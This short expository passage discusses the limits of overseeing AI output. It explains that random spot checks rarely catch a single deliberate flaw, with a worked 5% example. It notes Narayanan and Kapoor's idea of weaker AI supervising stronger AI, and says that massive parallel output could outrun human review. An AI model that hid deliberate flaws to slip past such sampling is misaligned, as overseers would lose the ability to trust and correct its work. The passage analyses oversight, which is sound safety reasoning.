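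Checking a random sample is a good way to find widespread faults but a poor way to find a single deliberate flaw. Suppose a system produces a design with 1,000 parts, and an expert has time to inspect 50 chosen at random. If 100 parts are faulty, the expert will almost certainly find at least one. If only one part contains a deliberate flaw, the chance of finding it is 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could supervise more capable ones. This would allow more parts to be checked, but the supervising system would have to be able to detect flaws it couldn't have designed.

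People could lose track of a machine's work even without these differences. If a company ran 10,000 emulations of one honest clerk at a hundred times human speed, they would do as much work as a million clerks. Each page might be easy to understand, but the company could not hire enough people to read them all.
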